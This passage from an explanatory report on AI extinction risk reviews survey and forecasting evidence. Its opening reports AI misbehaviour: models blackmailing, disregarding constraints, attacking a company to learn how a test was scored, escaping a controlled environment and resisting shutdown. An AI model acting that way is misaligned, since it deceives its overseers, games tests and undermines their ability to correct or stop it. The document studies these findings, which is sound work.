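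In September OpenAI announced more cases of misalignment. In one, according to Scripps News, an unreleased model had instructed itself to "disregard its normal constraints". The announcement is evidence that such behaviour continues and that OpenAI looks for it, but it can't cover cases OpenAI missed. Anthropic said its safeguards against misuse had blocked a request for help with research aimed at making the chikungunya virus progressively more harmful, Gulf News reports.

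In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, its newest model, Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment as low. A system card is the document in which the company describes a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic has an interest in rating its own product well, although it has also published embarrassing results, including the blackmail study. The low rating doesn't contradict Hubinger's forecast, which is about later models.

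The tests and incidents bear on the three premises as follows.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems pursue goals that diverge from their instructions | Blackmail in a fictional company; an attack on a real one to learn how a test was scored | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini always complied once the instructions were clear |
| They can act effectively in the world | Hundreds of agents took part in a real intrusion | The intrusion was confined to computers |
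| Safeguards fail | Agents escaped a controlled environment, and their developer took a week to identify them | People stopped the intrusion; Anthropic blocked the chikungunya request |

### From a break-in to extinction

None of these results comes close to extinction. Thorstad breaks the reasoning from them into three steps: some present systems resist shutdown in some situations; some future systems will therefore probably do so too, unless somebody intervenes; and some will therefore resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He thinks even sceptics would accept the first two steps. The third doesn't follow, because everyone's death would set back most goals. A model that ignores a shutdown message to finish its maths problems gives up very little, but a system that cared even partly about people's welfare or wishes would have a strong reason to let them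 stop it before it killed them all.

This is a good objection to extrapolating directly from the shutdown tests. But it depends on a future system having such concerns and giving them enough weight, and the experiments don't measure either.

The physical world is another obstacle. Khlaaf points out that nuclear facilities are cut off from the public internet. Somebody had to carry Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, in on a USB drive. Xing adds that blueprints for chemical weapons are freely available online, but such weapons are rare because laws and police control the materials. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of "AI 2027", replies that people already ask AI which laboratory experiments to run, so a much cleverer system might trick someone into making a virus. The Hugging Face agents' attack provides no evidence about this, because it didn't require deceiving a scientist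 or handling living cells.

### What would change people's minds

Davila Montenegro says that a credible forecast should specify which observations would change it. The sceptics of the shutdown tests come close to meeting this standard. Google DeepMind's team looked for a survival drive where they most expected to find one, in a model that had clear instructions and information that a newer model would replace it. Resistance there would be much better evidence than anything Palisade found. Thorstad's objections imply that he would want to see resistance in several tasks with serious harm at stake.

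Barnett and colleagues make two claims that events could count against, though they don't name a result that would refute them. They say that AI became far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because companies released models, saw what went wrong and fixed it. If later models became harder to control despite such fixes, that would be evidence against this claim. They also say that the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems. They wrote this eight months before the attack on Hugging Face. By their standard, that attack makes hundreds of agents working together to break into a company's computers a plausible risk, though this falls far short of killing everyone.

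People who expect extinction have said less about what would change their minds. When CNN asked Larsen whether he doubted that the present path leads to superintelligence, he answered that it will happen unless people deliberately stop it. S.K. is more specific, and says that anyone rejecting Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would have to show that vastly powerful AI is impossible, that testing weaker systems makes it easy to align, or that alignment carries over easily from one system to the next.

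Researchers can already partly test whether safety methods that work on weaker models also work on stronger ones. They could find a method that stops a weaker model from evading shutdown or attacking outside targets, apply it unchanged to a stronger model, and measure how often it still works in tests the stronger model doesn't recognise as tests. If such methods kept working across generations of models, pessimists would have to explain why the next generation should be different. Optimists could no longer count on fixing problems as they appear if the methods kept failing.

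## Surveys and forecasts of the risk

No experiment has settled whether AI will cause human extinction, so people often ask experts how likely they think it is. One person's answer is called their p(doom). An insurer can count houses and fires to estimate that a house has a 0.3% chance of burning down in a year, but a p(doom) is a measure of how strongly a person believes something and is not based on such a count. It is hard to interpret without knowing the exact outcome, the deadline and any conditions.

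Three estimates of extinction risk quoted in September 2026 differ in their deadlines and conditions. Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. According to *Will AI kill us all – or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% with no deadline, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's figure is conditional, so he is not necessarily the most pessimistic of the three.

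Forecasts of "catastrophe" are even harder to interpret. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which people give estimates, see the group's answers, and then answer again. The experts thought that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk were each more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results if nobody acted to reduce them over the next five years. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026), so Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, would have counted as one.

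### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of the October 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part. AI Impacts asked 1,321 of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

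The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. If five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%, their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%. Both are correct, but a journalist can make the same group sound calm or alarmed by choosing which one to report. IFLScience called the 5% a mean, which makes researchers as a whole seem much less worried than they were.

Other participants answered differently worded versions. One version asked about extinction or disempowerment within the next 100 years, and the median was again 5%. Another asked about the same outcomes caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the median was 10%. The group's answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause these outcomes, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Depending on the wording, between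 41.2% and 51.4% of people gave a probability of at least 10%.

Professional forecasters have made the mistake of judging a specific scenario more likely than a broader event that includes it. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, even though its event was narrower. People tend to find an outcome more likely when they are given a cause, because the cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

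AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. On the general question, the median doubled to 10%, but the mean rose only to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The mean is the better guide to how much opinion changed, because people tend to answer in round numbers, and a median can then jump from 5% to 10% when a few people in the middle change their minds. Across all three wordings, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, so a few dozen lower answers would have brought the median below 10%. About a quarter gave at least 25%.

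The same researchers were even less consistent about dates. They gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead, the date for a 50% chance was 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so it is hard to see why automating them all should take another 56 years. Since researchers gave such different dates for nearly the same event, their answers about extinction probably also depend a good deal on how AI Impacts asked.

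### Who answers

In the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and about one in ten people replied. Of those who replied, 51% put the risk at 10% or more. The share among everyone invited would be about 5% if none of the non-respondents would have done the same, and about 95% if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone can't rule them out.

People who are worried or excited about AI may be more willing than others to fill in a long questionnaire about its future. AI Impacts tried to limit this problem in its 2023 survey by paying participants and telling them little about the questions in advance. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace answers critics of the survey and complains that misunderstandings have made its methods look weaker than they are. The precautions help, but they can't show what the people who didn't reply think.

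The survey also probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found participants. The SMARTmania article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje* describes interviews that Palisade Research recorded with current and former employees of these companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and called that absurdly high. Palisade admits that its interviewees are not a representative sample. It found them through its own contacts, safety researchers are over-represented, and people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

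Self-selection can have a large effect on survey results. Before a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI, the organisers asked the audience nearly the same question that AI researchers had answered in 2023. The audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, and also to the slightly different question and more than two years of progress in AI.

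Specialists in AI risk are also self-selected. People who find the arguments unconvincing usually work on something else, so a poll of specialists leaves out many who considered the case and rejected it. Philosophy of religion has the same problem. In a 2009 survey, about 72% of philosophers of religion believed in God or leaned that way, compared with about 15% of philosophers in general. The more likely explanation is that believers were more inclined to specialise in the subject, though the specialists may have found better arguments. We should be similarly careful about assuming that AI safety researchers are worried because they know more.

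Polls of the public avoid this sort of selection but have other problems. Between 13 and 15 September 2026, the polling firm Public First asked about 2,100 American adults for Politico whether AI might destroy humanity. Kommersant reports that 17% thought it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, or 63% in all. In each of the five other countries polled, more than half of adults also saw at least a moderate risk, according to Digi24. Coxon had resigned days earlier, so the American results may reflect temporary alarm. "Moderate" could also mean a 1% chance to one person and a 40% chance to another.

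Vague wording also makes expert surveys hard to interpret. In October 2026 the website Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, and 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, Playtech reports. A person could consistently hold both views, since a "major risk" need not be likely and might fall far short of extinction.

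### Forecasting tournaments

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make better predictions, held a forecasting tournament with 169 participants on threats to humanity. The participants included experts on particular threats and superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier competitions to predict events such as elections and wars. They worked in teams, and the institute rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

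The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. The institute counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. Participants also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median superforecaster put this at 2.13% and the median expert at 12%, at least four times their figures for extinction.

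The institute's newer project is a three-year panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere, who answer questions about AI every month or so (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Narayanan, a co-author of the paper, distrusts probabilities of extinction. His taking part is consistent with that view, because the panel mostly makes forecasts that can eventually be checked.

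In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute again asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of people within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports separate results for slow and rapid progress. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. The median expert gives a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The chances by 2030 are 0.08% and 1%.

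The institute did not ask for a probability of extinction in that round, but news reports can suggest that it did. A Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek says we will "probably not" all die from AI, but the panel's forecasts it cites are for a catastrophe that kills 10% of people. In the 2022 tournament, experts rated such a catastrophe about four times as likely as extinction, and superforecasters rated it nearly six times as likely.

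| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% |
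| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 10% |

In an early round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists what share of the panel would later say that each scenario best matched events, but it first reported the answers as the probabilities of those scenarios. The two can differ. A panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a fifth of the panel to mistake it for rapid, would answer 20% for the rapid scenario, even though she thought it impossible. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the error.

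### What two months of argument changed

People might disagree about the risk simply because they have not heard each other's best arguments. In 2023 the institute tested this with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents jointly design tests of their disagreement. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read background material, debated, and looked for the questions that divided them. The institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

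Each participant estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over two months, the worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

The two groups also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was independent testers concluding that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They calculated that learning whether this had happened should narrow the gap between them by only about one percentage point out of twenty. Their expectations for the next few years were fairly similar, and they disagreed mostly about what would happen after that. The sceptics expected slower change and more obstacles, and thought such an unusual claim needed stronger evidence. The worried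 group thought building something more intelligent than humans was dangerous enough that the burden of proof fell on anyone who called it safe.

The two groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, by causing extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the worried group 40%. So a good part of their disagreement was about when AI would do harm and how bad it would be. The figures for 2100 alone could give the false impression that the sceptics thought AI was basically harmless.

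Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, found something similar without asking anyone to debate. They used language models to break down what guests said about AI on 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast* into conclusions and the premises behind them. For existential risk, they compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones, pair by pair, to find the premises on which each pair conflicted. They picked out the root disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

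| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The two sides agreed more than one might expect about the present state of AI, and nearly everyone thought extinction would be bad. They disagreed about what will happen and why. Pessimists most often argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals incompatible with human survival. Optimists most often argued that there is no credible route to superintelligence any time soon, and some added that a designed machine would lack the drives that evolution gave animals.

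Koçak and colleagues did not count analogies separately, but their main example shows how heavily arguments about AI risk can rely on them. Yann LeCun, the AI pioneer who dismisses the danger, says that people will have AI assistants that block manipulative messages as a spam filter does, and that past technologies have always led to countermeasures. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. One of their root disagreements is whether the history of countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second try. This is really a disagreement about whether an analogy holds, though Koçak and colleagues class it as one about facts. Yampolskiy's own analogy is weak, because the laws of physics rule out perpetual motion but no known law rules out controlling an AI.

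The study is limited because Lex Fridman chose the guests and the language models may have misread some disagreements, although two human reviewers had no objection to 196 of the 200 arguments they checked. Still, two very different methods led to the same finding, that the disagreement is mostly about causes and forecasts. This is somewhat encouraging, since evidence can change forecasts more easily than values. But the adversarial collaboration suggests that little of that evidence will arrive before 2030.

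### Asking the language models

In November 2026 the psychologist Julian Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, word for word, five times each. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk 2026) reports a median answer of 10.0%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 3.5% to 15.8%. The middle 90% of the human researchers' answers in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%.

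Language models may agree more than people do because they learn from overlapping collections of human writing, which include newspaper reports of what AI researchers think. In 2023 the campaigners Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin told a large online audience that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction from losing control of AI. Their claim came from a question that about 160 people had answered in 2022. A model that gives 10% may be repeating a number it has read many times. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like.

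Statisticians have a formula for how much a crowd is worth when its members share their mistakes. If *n* people make errors of similar size, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*, averaging their answers is about as good as averaging those of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent people. Suppose the correlation between any two models is 0.5, a figure invented for illustration. Then 241 models are worth about two independent opinions, and adding a million more would still leave the total at two. If the correlation is 0.9, all the models together are worth about 1.1. Ludwig Wittgenstein described a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. Asking more models is quite like buying more copies.

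Newer models' estimates were closer together than those of older models. This might mean that models are getting better at judging the risk, but it might equally mean that developers increasingly use the same data and similar training methods. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. Kauk calculates that a typical model's estimate rises from 7.0% at the cheap end of the market to 13.2% at the expensive end. He leaves open whether the models have any real insight into what systems like them can do, and suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether their answers change. Until someone does that, the 10% figure is weaker evidence about what AI will do than about what people have written on the subject.

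### How the forecasters have done

Some of the shorter-term forecasts from the 2022 tournament can already be checked, unlike those about 2100. Participants predicted how well AI would do by mid-2024 on three standard tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. They also predicted when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025.

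| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | AI experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The result on the mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The result on the general knowledge test | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| The result on the reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated the speed of progress, the superforecasters by more. This is some reason to think the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk was too low, especially if it depended on AI improving slowly. The expert panel's median for catastrophe by 2100 is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, which suggests that the speed of progress could matter a lot. However, the institute found no clear relationship between how well individual participants did on the short-term questions and how worried they were about extinction. Four results about test scores also provide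 little evidence about whether a capable AI would turn on people, as opposed to how soon it will exist.

AI researchers have also revised their forecasts of when machines will outperform humans at every task. In 2016 they gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions an older pattern, in which forecasters put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. The 2024 forecast, 18 years away, fits that pattern, but the 2016 forecast, 45 years away, doesn't. The researchers have mostly revised their forecasts in response to faster progress, and may have to do so again.

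### The case against using the numbers

In their 2024 essay "AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy", Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government should act on a probability only if it rests on a reference class of similar past cases, a tested theory, or the judgement of forecasters with a good record on such questions. Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI rest on none of these. A calculation such as Carlsmith's doesn't solve the problem, because its inputs are personal judgements too.

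Superforecasters have excellent records, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at predicting elections carries over to extinction. The usual way of scoring forecasts gives some support to their doubt. Forecasters commonly receive a Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If an event's true probability is *q* and a forecaster says *p*, her average score is worse by (*p* − *q*)² than if she had said *q*. Saying 60% when the true probability is 50% therefore worsens her average score by 0.01. Saying 1% when the true probability is 0.01% worsens it by only about 0.0001, though she has exaggerated the risk a hundredfold. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record even if she was very bad at judging very small probabilities.

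The usual reply is that governments' decisions imply probabilities even when nobody states them. American officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that rate, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth about $4.4 quadrillion. A government that rejects a $44 billion safety programme because it costs too much is acting as if the programme would lower the chance of extinction by less than one in 100,000.

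This seems right, but it shows only that officials need some view of the risk, not that the median survey answer is a good estimate. They also seldom need an exact figure. In this example they need to know only whether the programme would lower the risk by more or less than one in 100,000, and someone who thinks extinction has a 1% chance may well give the same answer as someone who says 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prefer measures that make sense across a wide range of estimates, such as better defences against cyberattacks. That is sensible where such measures exist, but it helps less in deciding whether to halt AI development for a long time, which could be essential if the risk is 20% and a terrible waste if it is one in a million.

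### What opinion can show

Surveys can refute some claims about what informed people think, though they can't establish the probability of extinction. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, about 760 researchers who had published at leading conferences put the chance of extinction or comparable disempowerment at 10% or more. They may be wrong, but nobody can fairly say that only cranks and salesmen take the danger seriously, even if all of the roughly 18,000 people who didn't reply think the idea is nonsense.

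About 730 researchers in the same survey gave less than 10%, and that count also holds if everyone who didn't reply is very worried about AI. Answers to the same question in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%. Informed people don't regard extinction from AI as absurd, but they disagree about how likely it is.
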